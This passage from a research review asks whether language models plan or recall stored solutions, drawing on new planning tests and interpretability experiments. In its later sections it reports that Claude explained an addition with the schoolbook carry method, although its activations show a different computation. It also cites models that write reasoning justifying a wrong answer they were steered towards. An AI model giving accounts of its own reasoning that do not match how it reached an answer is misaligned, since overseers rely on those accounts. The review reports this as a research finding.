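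A changed-rule variant stops being new once someone publishes it. The unpuzzles have been online since 2025, so a later model may answer "one" because it has read that this version's boat holds everyone. Changing the capacity again makes the puzzle new. If the boat carries 190 kg, the answer is three: Brook, Chris and Dusty cross, Dusty returns, and then Dusty crosses with Alex and the supplies. This version also requires a short plan, because the subject must choose a first group that leaves few enough people for the second trip.

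## Planning tasks built from scratch

A changed puzzle keeps most of the original's text, which a model may have read. Researchers can instead write a new planning task. It can be new in three senses, each of which rules out a different kind of stored solution.

A new instance keeps a task's rules but changes its details. For example, a program can generate a Blocksworld problem with an arrangement of blocks that nobody has used. A model cannot have memorised the answer, but it may have learned a procedure for the whole domain, as Belcamino and colleagues' small model did. A new story also replaces the setting, objects and wording. The traveller who packs an adapter is a new story for the box task. A model can't recognise such a task by its words, but it may recognise how the parts are connected. Structural novelty changes those connections, so no stored solution fits the whole task. A model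 could still have stored solutions to the parts, and a task that was new in every part would make no sense to any subject.

New instances take little work to produce. In *INTUIT*, Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues generated 5,760 common-sense questions from 24 story templates that experts wrote without language models. In one template, somebody either puts a gift down gently or drops it, and a program varies the names, the places and the gift. These questions do not test planning, but a planning test could use the same method. New structures take more work because someone has to invent each one.

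### Routes through unfamiliar rooms

In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (2023), Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues made an early attempt to give language models planning tasks the models could not have read. A cognitive map is an internal representation of how places or things connect, which lets a subject find a route it has never taken. The idea comes from Edward Tolman's experiments, in which rats explored a maze without reward and then quickly found the shortest route once a reward appeared.

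The researchers took six graphs, or networks of connected points, from published experiments with people. Those participants had watched videos or images and pressed keys, so the researchers had to write the first text versions, describing the points as rooms, people or objects. This made the stories and wording new, although the structures had already been published. The researchers also pointed GPT-4 to a figure in one of the original papers and asked it to explain the experiment and draw the map. GPT-4 could not do this, which is weak evidence that the task was new to it, as with other failed requests to describe a test.

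In one of the simplest prompts, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, where a chest holds $10. Room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, where a chest holds $50, so the best first choice is room 2. The prompt then changes the doors so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5. Room 1 is now the better choice, although the text never describes a complete walk from room 1 to the $50. A subject that simply repeats the choice that led to more money before the change will therefore fail.

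Momennejad and colleagues tested eight models. They ran each prompt 30 times at each of three randomness settings for the three OpenAI models, but only once per setting for the other five, so those results are less certain. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 averaged 0.99 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. It averaged 0.60 when the connections changed as in the example.

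The models made three kinds of error, mostly on graphs with dense clusters of points. They used connections that did not exist, took longer routes than necessary, or went round in loops. More than a fifth of GPT-4's four-step plans included an invented connection. When GPT-4 had to find the shortest path to a point one cluster away, it failed in all 30 runs at the lowest randomness setting and succeeded in at most 10% of runs at the others. The models could list the connections correctly when asked, so misreading the description does not explain the errors. Nor does the size of the graph, since the models did worse on a tree with 7 points than on a graph of parallel lines with 12.

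Momennejad and colleagues suggest that the models did better on the simple graphs because the prompt spelled out every route, so a model only had to retrieve a route and perhaps change one step. For the clustered graphs, the prompt gave single connections, and the model had to assemble the route itself. A task can therefore be new to a model and still require little planning if the prompt contains most of the solution.

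The researchers had no human scores for the text versions, so nobody knows how hard those versions are for people. The models they tested are also old. Corrêa and colleagues found that newer models have solved far larger planning tasks, so the low scores do not apply to them.

### Choosing an unlikely tool

In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote 20 tasks to prevent models from relying on which words often occur together. In each task, two wrong objects are associated with the missing tool and the right object is not, so a subject that follows associations will tend to choose wrongly. In one task, someone wants to take a hot cake out of the oven but has no oven mittens, only a balloon, a saucepan lid, a beach towel and a chef's hat. The towel is the right choice, although the lid and the hat are the objects that belong in a kitchen.

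In their second experiment, the researchers tested 296 people and four models. Some participants chose from four objects and others from nine, four of which were associated with the missing tool. The table gives the average percentage of correct choices.

| Subject | Four objects | Nine objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2 | 79.1 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 71.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 65.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0 | 32.3 |
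| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 35.3 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 |

When the prompt told GPT-4o to evaluate each of the four objects before choosing, it reached 86.0%, which is not reliably different from the human score. The models' written answers in the first experiment help explain the gap between the older and newer models. In one task, the right object for sweeping a floor without a broom was a wig. GPT-3.5 never chose it, and its written answers gave the reason that a wig is not a cleaning tool. GPT-4o chose the wig every time because, according to its answers, the strands could act like bristles. But both models did very badly when the task was to cut a cucumber into cubes. The right object was a ruler, which 80% of people chose, but the models tended to choose a vegetable peeler.

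Many planning tasks involve working out what an object would do in an unusual role. Gjerde and colleagues' tasks require little more than that, because the problem is in front of the subject and one action solves it. They wrote the questions themselves but adapted the format from an earlier study, and some of the solutions are newer than others. A model has probably read that a folded towel can protect the hands from a hot dish, but it is less likely to have read about sweeping with a wig.

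### Planning a conversation

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) built a task with a less familiar structure. Theory of mind is the ability to understand what others do in terms of what they believe and want. In their game, MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects the same three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

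The target is a computer program with fixed preferences. It chooses the proposal that best fits them given the information it has. It accepts everything it is told and answers questions truthfully, but it never volunteers information. Suppose the persuader wants proposal A, and the target, which favors safety and fast development, initially prefers C. If the persuader reveals that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, the target switches to A. If the persuader then reveals the advantages of B, the target chooses B.

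The researchers used a program to generate games in which revealing two particular facts wins, while revealing nothing, revealing everything, or talking only about the preferred proposal loses. A persuader therefore cannot win reliably with a standard strategy such as praising its own side.

In one condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and a single well-chosen message can win. In the other, this information is hidden, so the persuader has to realise it needs the information, ask for it, decide when it knows enough, and then choose what to reveal. A follow-up paper, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), gave the same game to OpenAI's o3. The table shows the percentage of games each persuader won, with about 200 games per condition.

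| Persuader | Information visible | Information hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 124 people | 22 | 29 |
| o1-preview | 78 | Not reliably above 10 |
| o3 | 65 | 6 |
| Revealing six facts at random | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The first study's figures for o1-preview's score with hidden information are inconsistent. One reported difference implies 10% and another 18%. Either way, both models did much better than people when they could see the target's knowledge and values, and worse than people when they could not.

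o3's 65% shows that it can often work out which facts to reveal. With hidden information, it asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as much (5.3 disclosures against 2.5). Since only two facts are needed and too many lose the game, this is a poor strategy. The follow-up study interprets it as a lack of planning based on a causal understanding of other minds. It also lists other possible causes, including limited working memory, difficulty keeping track of who knows what, and a target that is less cooperative than a normal conversation partner.

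If planners win only as often as people did (29%), a player who discloses information at random is only 1.3 times as likely to lose a given game as one who plans. One loss is therefore weak evidence of random disclosure, but o3's result comes from about 200 games. The version of o3 tested dates from April 2025, three months before the first paper appeared, so its training data is unlikely to have included a description of the game.

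o3 did better when people played the target. It then won more games than human persuaders, although the difference was reliable only when the information was visible. People can respond to rhetoric and may mention their preferences unasked, so a persuader can succeed with them without planning what to find out. The program is an unnatural partner, but it excludes those easier routes.

### A new spoon test in text

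MindGames requires several steps of planning, but the subject never has to choose an object for a problem it encountered earlier. The following design, which is an illustration and not a published experiment, does require this.

A postwoman called Mira reaches a closed gate on a mountain pass. A notice says that the gate opens at the sound of a whistle, locks for a day if smoke reaches it, and is not affected by colours. Beside the gate is a pool of water. The ground is bare rock, with no sand. Mira cannot whistle and has nothing to burn, so she turns back. She spends the afternoon delivering letters in a village, helps to mend a fence and listens to a quarrel about a goat. In the evening, she visits a shop in the next valley, where she may take one of six objects, each labelled with what it does. She will set out over the pass again in the morning. The text ends with the question of which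 object she should take.

| Object | Label | What choosing it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Sorl | Whistles when wet | The subject combined the notice with the surroundings |
| Vennet | Smokes when wet | It remembered the pool but not what opens the gate |
| Brask | Whistles when buried in sand | It remembered the notice but not the lack of sand |
| Tolp | Smokes when buried in sand | It remembered neither, or guessed |
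| Ludge | Turns red when wet | It remembered only the pool, or guessed |
| Pim | Turns red when buried in sand | It guessed |

A second version of the story swaps "whistle" and "smoke" in the notice, so the vennet becomes the right choice and the sorl would lock the gate. Because the two versions contain the same words, a subject can't succeed in both by picking the tool that looks more useful or the object whose label shares the most words with the story. The labels appear only in the shop, so the subject can't choose an object while reading about the gate and then recall that choice later.

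The researcher can also vary how far ahead the subject has to look. In the short version, Mira puts the sorl in the pool, the sorl whistles, and the gate opens. In a longer version, the gate opens when a bell rings and locks when a drum beats, and according to the notice, a whistle sets off the bell and smoke sets off the drum. The right object stays the same, but it takes one more step to affect the gate. The short version should include an equally long passage about some other bell and drum, so that both versions require the same amount of reading.

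One item is not enough, because a subject that guesses has a one-in-six chance of being right. Suppose the researcher writes twelve independent items, each with its own place, objects and rules, and tosses a coin to decide which version of each to use. The probability of getting exactly k items right by guessing is

P(k) = C(12, k) × (1/6)ᵏ × (5/6)¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of twelve. Adding the values for k = 6 to k = 12 gives about 0.8%. Six correct answers are therefore good evidence against guessing.

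Getting at least six items right is poor evidence against a half-solution. A subject that remembers the pool but not the notice might always choose between the sorl and the vennet, and would be right half the time. It would have a 61% chance of getting at least six items right but only a 1.9% chance of getting at least ten, so ten is a better threshold. A planner with a 90% chance of solving each item would reach ten 89% of the time. Reaching ten would therefore favour planning over the half-solution by about 46 to 1.

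The researcher should also ask simple questions about each story, such as what opens the gate and whether there is sand nearby. When Prunty and colleagues asked such questions, GPT-4o correctly answered 96% of the comprehension questions but only 59% of the questions on background knowledge, such as which objects in a story were fragile.

A pass would still have several possible explanations. The gate, the objects and the labels are new, but the test keeps the structure of the spoon test. A model may have learned from other stories that an obstacle near the beginning will matter at the end, and may use that rule to find the relevant part of the text. To test for this, the researcher could add items in which a farmer wedges the gate open during the afternoon and the shopkeeper mentions that a pim sells for a good price in the next town. A subject that applies the rule automatically would still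 take the sorl.

A model might also find the sorl by checking each label against two requirements, "whistle" and "wet", without considering what Mira would do at the gate. The longer chains make this harder but do not rule it out. Finally, the model does not need long-term memory for this test, as a child or an ape would. In the story, an afternoon in the village separates the problem from the choice, but the passage about the gate is still in the model's input when it chooses.

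### How many items, and how different?

Animal experiments show that the number of items can change how a subject solves a task. In matching-to-sample, the subject sees a picture and must choose the same picture from several. A person would apply one rule to every trial. *Position*, a paper on what language-model researchers can learn from studies of animals, describes a 1967 experiment in which chimpanzees chose correctly more than 90% of the time. Control trials showed that they had learned separately which choice earned food in each arrangement they had practised, and had not learned to match.

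Pigeons can learn the task either way. In a 2008 study that the same paper describes, pigeons trained with 24 pictures memorised the individual cases, while pigeons trained with up to 768 used the matching rule. The kind of picture and the procedure were the same in both cases. A rule is presumably easier to learn when there are too many cases to learn one by one. Katz, Wright and Bodily (2007), in *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning*, argue that conclusions about which species can learn abstract concepts depend on the subjects' learning strategy and the test procedure.

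Similar tasks in a language model's training data are the equivalent of the pigeons' pictures. A published test of 20 questions is small enough to memorise, as 24 pictures were for the pigeons. A larger test is harder to memorise, but a model can store far more than a pigeon, so 768 items offer no particular protection. Even after training on 40,000 problems, Belcamino and colleagues' model gained no ability outside the domains it had practised.

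The number of different structures therefore matters as well as the number of items. The 5,760 questions in INTUIT come from 24 templates, and a model that has learned one template may answer hundreds of questions correctly. The spoon test has the same weakness if all twelve items use two triggers and three effects, as the story about Mira does. The chance of passing by guessing would be the same, but a model that knew one trick could pass all twelve. Some items should depend on other relations, such as an object that works only after another event has happened, or one that stops working if Mira takes a particular route.

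### Tests in which the subject has to act

An animal in a maze has to find out where the corridors lead, whereas the models in the CogEval study could read a description. A simulated environment can make an artificial subject's situation more like the animal's. Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, built an arena with walls, ramps, tunnels, pushable boxes, and spheres that stand for food. The subject is a ball that can roll forwards and backwards and turn, and it sees the arena through a simulated camera. The environment came with 300 tests based on animal experiments.

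Beyret and colleagues explain that developers normally train an artificial agent on many mazes and then test it on new mazes from the same source. By contrast, a psychologist who wants to know how an animal finds its way usually studies what it does the first time it meets a type of maze, and would regard practice on similar mazes as a flaw in the experiment.

An agent with no experience would also fail, because it would not know that it can push a box or that a wall blocks its way. The researchers therefore provided a playground where agents could learn such facts. In the competition that used the environment, developers could train their agents on any arrangement of objects, but the organisers kept the tests secret until the end. The agents could thus arrive with general know-how, as animals do, without having practised the test.

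Beyret and colleagues designed the environment for agents that learn by trial and error, but a language model that accepts images could also act in it if a program converted its written commands into movements. Having read about detour experiments would help the model less directly than in a written test. It might remember that the animal should go round a transparent barrier, but still have to recognise the barrier on camera and find a way round it. Even with a good plan, it could fail because of poor vision or clumsy steering. MindGames uses no images but has a similar problem, because a persuader that would choose the right facts can lose by not asking the right questions. An interactive test should therefore include a version in which the subject already has the information it needs, as MindGames does.

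### How novelty wears off

Publishing a new task, like publishing a changed puzzle, can put it in the training data of later models. Momennejad and colleagues put all their prompts online, and Moore and colleagues released their data, code and a playable version of MindGames. Other researchers need these materials to check the results. But a later model may have been trained on the winning strategy of asking first and then revealing only two facts, which would help it in every new game the program generates.

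A task can also leak before publication. A company may keep the prompts that researchers send to its models and use them in later training. To avoid this, Momennejad and colleagues used, where possible, versions of the models from before their own pilot studies.

Programs that generate tasks seem to solve the problem, because they can produce new items for every test. They can also produce practice material. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) describes a generator designed for both purposes. It covers more than 30 types of planning task, including timetables, staff rotas, travel routes and emergency response. One language model writes a problem and a checklist for marking it, a second tries to solve it, and a third marks the solution. If the second model meets every requirement, the generator makes basic constraints less likely in the next problem and harder ones more likely.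 This produces problems near the limit of what current models can solve, which are useful for both testing and training.

Zhao and colleagues trained models on the problems using reinforcement learning. The models improved on two collections of travel-planning tasks not used in training, and on more general tests of following instructions. The researchers conclude that the models learned to combine constraints and did not just imitate templates. The gains outside travel planning support this conclusion. The travel results are harder to interpret because routing and travel is one of the generator's six task families, so the models had practised closely related problems.

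The improvement fits Belcamino and colleagues' suggestion that a transferable ability might appear after training on many more domains. However, the two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so the number of domains may not explain why only training with PlanningBench transferred.

Such training could make a model better at planning while making its test scores harder to interpret. A test therefore has to be new to the particular model being tested, and the researcher should record when the items were written, who has seen them, and whether the model's developers had access to the generator. The researcher can also keep some structures out of the public generator. If later models improve on the public structures but not on equally difficult secret ones, practice is a more likely explanation than a general gain in planning.

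## Evidence from inside the network

When a model's answers do not show whether it planned a solution or recalled one, researchers with a copy of the model can record what the network computes before it answers, and change those computations to see the effect on the answer.

A network processes text in successive stages called layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations depend on the text. A model has to retrieve a stored solution from its weights through its activations, so task recall and online planning should both leave traces there, and these traces are hard to tell apart.

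### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from a network's activations. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes to study rhyming couplets. Given the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", for example, a model might add "and hoped that dawn would end the night". Ma and Rui recorded the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and trained a probe to predict its last word:

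p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, and W and b are numbers learned from 1,000 couplets. The softmax function turns the result into a probability for each token in the model's vocabulary. If the probe also works on couplets it was not trained on, the activations at the line break contain information about the ending.

The model may not use the information that a probe finds. For example, the network may have copied the sound of "fright" to the line break, but use "fright" itself when it produces the rhyme. A later word can also be predictable without any planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, although counting in twos requires no plan.

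Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing its activations and seeing whether the output changes. Ma and Rui ran a model on two opening lines with different rhymes and copied the activations at one position from one run into the other. They counted how often the model's second line ended with the substituted rhyme.

They tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the rhyme far better from the line break than from the tokens after it, but only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Replacing its activations there produced the substituted rhyme in up to 63% of completions. The same replacement had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which relied on the last word of the first line throughout. The 63% figure is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts, but the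 contrast with the other two models is clear.

### A rhyming word chosen in advance

A 2025 study by Anthropic, which develops Claude, provides the best-known evidence that a language model can choose a word before writing the words that lead to it. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had trained a second network to break Claude's activations down into features, components that are each active mainly for one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line.

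When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the ending also changed, because the "like" comparison no longer suited it. The researchers also activated features for words that did not belong in the poem. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", activating "green" led Claude to write "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across 25 poems, activating "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

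The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Claude does not always plan its rhymes or the method missed some features. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence is a few persuasive examples, and that outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because the model is closed.

Recall of a memorised poem could also explain both an early trace of a line's last word and the effect of suppressing that trace. If a model has memorised "Twinkle, twinkle, little star", a feature for "are", the last word of the second line, may already be active at the end of the first line because the model has begun to retrieve the second. Suppressing the feature might disrupt the retrieval and make the model write something else.

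When the researchers supplied a new word, "green", the result was harder to explain by recall. A stored couplet has its own ending, so retrieving one would not produce a line that leads to the new word. Claude could evidently fit a line to a target the poem had not suggested. It may still have used stock phrases such as "verdant green", and the experiment does not show how Claude chooses a target for itself.

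To guard against memorised couplets, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write 985 new first lines. This makes recall less likely but does not rule it out, because a model can reproduce a line from its training data when asked for a new one. The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed more than half the time, but they found the rhyming word had little influence on the words before it.

Maar and colleagues did find such an influence in all 23 open models they tested. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations for first lines with two different rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", and added it to the activations at the end of a new first line. Gemma 2 9B then wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing". To check that the earlier words led towards the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the final rhyming word and had the model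 complete what was left. It produced a word with the right rhyme more often than chance.

These results may be compatible. Changing the activations for the last word of the first line may have much the same effect as changing the word itself. The required sound could then influence the second line before the model has selected a particular rhyming word. Hanna and Ameisen, by contrast, looked for features that represented the planned word.

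### Two criteria and 60 programming tasks

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, derived a general test for planning from the rabbit example. They define a model as planning if one of its features meets two criteria while the model is producing an earlier token. First, the feature must encode a specific later token, which they check by seeing whether that token is among those the feature promotes most strongly. Second, the feature must influence the steps before that token. Suppressing it must change the next token and at least one other token before the later one, and must remove the later token from the output. If a feature encodes the later token but affects the output only just before that token appears, they call this improvisation.

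They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than those in Ma and Rui's main comparison. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both criteria. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where information about the sound of "grab it" combined with the idea of compulsion in "had to". A model can thus complete the couplet without choosing the rhyme in advance.

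Nainani and colleagues then applied the test to 60 short programming tasks from MBPP that Gemma-2-2B could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and reached no verdict on the other 36. They give no verdict if, for example, the later token already appears in the prompt or suppressing the feature makes the model write nonsense.

In one of the planning cases, the model had to write a program that arranges a list of digits into the largest possible number. Just before it wrote "digits", a feature for "sort" was already active. With that feature suppressed, the model began with a different variable and never sorted the digits, and the program failed its tests.

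The researchers also tested the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has not been further trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. This suggests the classification reflects a real difference between the tasks, although the planning tasks may simply be harder.

### Can a stored sequence meet both criteria?

Another of the planning cases shows how recall could meet the criteria. The task was to compute a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a pyramid with a triangular base. The formula for a pyramid with n layers is

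T(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2) / 6

so four layers contain 4 × 5 × 6 / 6 = 20 balls. Before Gemma-2-2B wrote the formula's first bracket, a feature was already promoting the "2" in (n + 2). When the researchers suppressed it, the model abandoned the formula and wrote a program that adds 1 to the previous tetrahedral number, which is wrong.

The feature meets both criteria, but the model may have memorized the formula. Retrieving a formula as a unit could activate a feature for a later symbol, and suppressing that feature could block the retrieval. The model would then fall back on something worse, as it did here.

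Recall is a real possibility for these tasks. MBPP is public, and Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates of all its problems in another model's training data. Nainani and colleagues chose programming tasks partly because Gemma 2 had trained on plenty of code.

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest task raises the same problem. A model has to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", and it can choose correctly between "a" and "an" only if it already represents the noun. In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" were active before the article, and suppressing them made "an" less likely. This fits their definition of planning, which requires that a representation of a later word cause that word and shape the text before it. But they chose tasks that models had probably seen in training, because models tend to do better on those.

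They consider the objection that the model may store "an accountant" as a single unit. In reply, they cite a similar result for sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", which is less likely to be a stored phrase. That answers the objection about stored phrases, but the model could still have recalled which profession handles financial records without comparing any alternatives.

A model reciting a text from memory would fail the two criteria if each token prompted only the next one, because no feature would encode a later token in advance. Online planning could also fail them if no single token stands for the goal. The criteria detect writing towards a target, but they do not show whether the model worked out the target, or the steps towards it, at the time of the test.

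Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers find a feature meeting both criteria in 80% of cases where the model plans online, 60% where it retrieves a stored formula, and 5% where it improvises. Finding such a feature would then favour online planning over improvisation by 16 to 1, but over recall by only about 1.3 to 1.

### Looking for the path not chosen

A model that compares several actions has to represent more than one of them, but it can recall a stored answer without representing any alternatives. Researchers have therefore looked for representations of options that a model did not choose.

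Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small networks to find routes through randomly generated sets of connected points. Each puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy, which did not share any intermediate points. The researchers compressed the activations from before the answer into a short code, did the same for the routes, and measured how much information the codes shared:

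I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

In this formula, p(a, b) is the proportion of puzzles in which codes a and b occur together, and the sum covers all pairs of codes. If the codes are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a) × p(b), so every logarithm and the total are zero.

When routes had four points, including the start and the goal, the networks' activations in solved puzzles shared 7.60 times as much information with the unused correct route as with the decoy. For routes of six points, the ratio was 1.45. The networks solved 92% of the puzzles with four-point routes and 60% of those with six-point routes.

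The activations carried information further ahead in some tasks than in others. When networks continued sentences in an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens, but in route-finding it stayed high for later points. On the short routes, the activations contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as if the network had worked backwards from the goal.

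These networks were trained on the puzzle itself, so they may have been applying a procedure learned in training. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not change the activations, so their results cannot show that the networks used the information about the other route. A network might also encode that route just by marking which points connect to the goal, without comparing the two routes.

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, set a stricter test for Gemma-4-31B, a general language model. Each test "world" is a text that lists possible moves and rewards, and the model chooses between two paths by answering A or B. A program generated the worlds with arbitrary labels, so the model could not have memorized the answers. In a preliminary test, the model chose correctly in all 60 two-step worlds and in 48 of 60 four-step worlds.

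Sion recorded the model's activations just before the answer and trained a probe on them to identify which of six candidates was a particular point on the unchosen path. The worlds came in pairs with the same best choice but different unchosen paths. The probe had to be right in both worlds of a pair to score, so guessing would succeed about 1 time in 36 (0.028). Sion registered the analysis in advance and ran it once on 293 new pairs. The probe scored 0.020. A baseline without access to the activations, which used seven features of the text and the model's choice, scored 0.195.

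The fault may have been in the probe, since later checks showed that it could not reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt. An improved probe scored 0.688 on the development data, but it could have reached this score by elimination. Only two points were possible at that depth, one on each path, so a probe that recognised the chosen point could infer the other. A program written to use this strategy scored 0.818.

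Sion then designed pairs of worlds in which elimination would not work. The unchosen path now forked, with one branch leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the two branches were swapped between the worlds. The chosen action and the activations for the two candidate labels were identical in both worlds, so a probe that used only these would give the same answer twice and could not score above 0.5. To do better, it needed information about the fork from the activations just before the answer.

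The probe first passed sensitivity checks. It identified a point on the chosen path from twelve candidates with an accuracy of 0.886, and the continuation of that path with 0.756. For the unchosen continuation, accuracy was only 0.521, and chance alone would produce a score at least this high about 18% of the time (p = 0.18). Accuracy rose to 0.703 when the rules that differed came earlier in the text, so that the activations for the labels could differ too. The probe could therefore recover some information about the unchosen path under those conditions, but this does not show that the model compared the paths.

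Sion does not conclude that the model had no representation of the unchosen path. The study covers one model and one type of probe, and the follow-up was exploratory. If the true advantage over guessing were 0.02, about what Sion observed, even a new test with roughly 600 groups of worlds would detect it only about 35% of the time.

The two studies are compatible. The unused routes in Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' puzzles were correct, whereas Sion looked for a path that there was good reason to reject. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also measured information about a whole route, averaged over many puzzles, in networks trained for the task. Elimination probably does not explain their result, because knowing the chosen route rules out its intermediate points for both the other correct route and the decoy.

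Finding no trace of a rejected option is also weak evidence against planning. In Sion's worlds, for example, a model could start from the largest reward and work backwards to the first move. That would be online planning, even though the model might never represent the details of the worse path.

### Why the items must still be new

Internal evidence can show whether an answer depended on intermediate steps. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin", and when the researchers replaced them with features for "California", it answered "Sacramento". If the model had only linked Dallas directly to Austin, changing the state should have made no difference. The researchers also found such a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so one answer can depend on both.

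Neither step required planning, because Claude had presumably learned both facts in training. But researchers could use the same method on a new planning task. In the longer version of the story about the postwoman Mira, the sorl's whistle sets off a bell that opens the gate, while a drum would lock it. They could look for activations that represent the bell when the model reads about the sorl, and replace them with activations for the drum. If the model then rejected the sorl, its choice would have depended on what the whistle leads to. A model that only matched the word "whistle" should still choose the sorl.

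This is evidence of online planning only if the story is new. A model trained on the story and its explanation could have stored the chain of events and might retrieve the bell on the way to the answer. The intervention could then change the model's choice even if the model had worked nothing out. The carrot couplet is no longer new, since the study of it is public. Tracing answers to influential training documents, as Ruis and colleagues did, could help show whether a later model had drawn on that study.

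The models that researchers have examined internally also differ from those that do best on planning tests. For example, outside researchers cannot inspect the activations of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did well on disguised tasks. Much of the internal evidence comes from smaller open models and from tasks that require little planning, such as rhyming or choosing between "a" and "an".

### Written reasoning as a record of planning

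Anyone who can see a model's written reasoning can study it without access to the network. A model that works out a course of action in this text is also planning online. Everything it writes becomes part of its input, so an early step can influence a later one.

An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it, and may describe a different process. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude for 36 + 59, it answered 95 and then explained that it had added 6 and 9 and carried the 1. But its activations showed that one set of features estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the network combined the results. The explanation described the method taught in schools, which Claude had probably learned from its training text.

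Reasoning written before the answer can also mislead. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers steered models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. Maar and colleagues regard this as planning, since the model already has an answer and writes towards it. In a spoon test, however, a model could similarly recall the right object and then write a convincing comparison of all six.

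A researcher can check whether the written reasoning produced the answer by stopping it at different points and asking for an answer immediately. If the model names the sorl before it has discussed any of the labels, the written comparison did not produce the choice. The early answer could still come from online planning in the activations, so this check tests only the role of the text. The researcher can also alter a step and let the model continue. If the answer changes to match the altered step, the model was using what it had written.

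What a model writes about a task is more informative than what it leaves out, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro's recognition of disguised domains. In the story about Mira, a model might consider the brask and reject it because there is no sand at the gate. If the story is new, the model cannot have copied this reasoning from a published solution, although it may have learned elsewhere to check a tool's requirements. On a familiar puzzle, the reasoning may come from memory, as o1's proof about the chameleons did.

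## Whether the reasoning behind animal tests carries over to language models

The requirement for new items applies to both written tests and measurements inside the network. It comes from research on animals and children, where experimenters worried mainly about rewards and practice. A language model's history is mostly text, so Suddendorf and Corballis's criteria for planning tests may not work the same way for it.

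### What becomes of the four criteria

Giving an animal a problem only once keeps it from learning during the test. A language model's weights stay fixed between conversations, so a researcher can give it the same problem in a hundred separate conversations and get a hundred first trials, whereas an ape has only one. All hundred trials come from one subject, however, so they show only how reliably that model solves that problem. Limiting the number of trials also doesn't control for what the model learned in training.

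Planning tests never required a problem to be entirely new. In Redshaw and Suddendorf's box task, the triangular key counted as new although the children had just used a square one. This is reasonable if the rival explanation is that the children choose whatever was rewarded before. For a language model, the rival explanation is that its training text supplied the answer, and text can do that without mentioning triangular keys. How new a problem is to a model therefore depends on how much of the solution its training text contained.

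Separating the problem from the choice is meant to remove cues and make the subject rely on long-term memory. Adding an afternoon of other events to a story does neither for a language model, because the passage about the problem stays in the model's input. This is like testing children who can still see the problem while they choose.

Redshaw and Suddendorf describe an earlier experiment in which three- and four-year-olds nearly always chose correctly right after encountering the problem, but after a 15-minute delay in another room, only the four-year-olds did better than chance. Even two-year-olds and great apes show some ability to think ahead when the future event is part of the current episode. A model that passes with the whole story in its input may have planned online, but it has not linked an episode in long-term memory to a later one.

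A test split across two conversations would be closer to the children's test. In the first, the model could read about Mira's gate among twenty other incidents and write a note of at most fifty words. In the second, it would see only its note and the objects in the shop. A note that mentions the whistle and the pool might show that the model anticipated a use for them, or only that the gate stood out from the other incidents. In a control version, Mira could announce that she is moving away for good. A model that anticipates what she will need should then leave the gate out of its note.

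Researchers test animals in several domains to rule out a specialised aptitude. They can easily write planning tasks about gates, kitchens and space stations for a language model, but its training text may have covered them all. Passes in ten domains are evidence against recall only if some of the domains were unfamiliar to the model. With an open model, researchers could choose domains by how rarely they occur in the training text, which would serve the purpose of testing in several domains better than choosing them by topic.

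### Does success count while recall remains possible?

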